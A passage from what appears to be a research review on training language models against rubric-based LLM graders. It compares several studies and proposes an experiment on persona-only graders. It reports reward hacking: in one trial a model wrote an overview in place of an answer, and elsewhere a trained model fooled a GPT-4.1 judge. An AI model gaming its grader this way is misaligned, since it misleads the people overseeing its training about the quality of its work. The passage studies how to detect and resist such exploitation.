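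This experiment put less pressure on the grader than Mahmoud's did. The researchers scored a fixed set of answers once, and the model learned from pairs of those answers without getting scores for new ones, so it had little chance to search for weaknesses in the grader. Even so, in early trials the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, and the researchers had to add a general requirement to every checklist to discourage this.

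Other studies found gains with GRPO, where the model does get new scores. Yang and colleagues trained three models on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. Their method, RubricArmor, revises rubrics after finding answers that exploit them. Every rubric method they tested improved all three models on two benchmarks, and RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. However, the judge was GPT-4.1, and Liu's experiment showed that a trained model can fool it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen et al., 2026) describes a method that splits broad criteria into narrower ones and removes any that are misaligned or redundant. Rewards rose by up to 160%, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubrics. A higher reward alone could be a sign of hacking, but the gains carried over to HealthBench's hardest questions and another benchmark.

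### Training against a persona alone

A search found no studies that trained a model against a grader given only a persona. The closest is *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews and compares rubrics written for each case with a judge that scores a few fixed dimensions. But that judge also has criteria, as did the plain judge in Viswanathan's experiment.

The plain judge's poor results suggest that general instructions make a weak reward, and a persona gives even less guidance about what to check. But nobody has measured how the same model behaves when it trains against each kind of prompt, so these results don't show that a persona-only grader is easier to exploit. A direct test would keep the judge, the trained model and the training prompts fixed, and compare a persona, a checklist, both and neither. People would need to rate the answers throughout, since a second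 model judge might also overrate answers that exploit the first.
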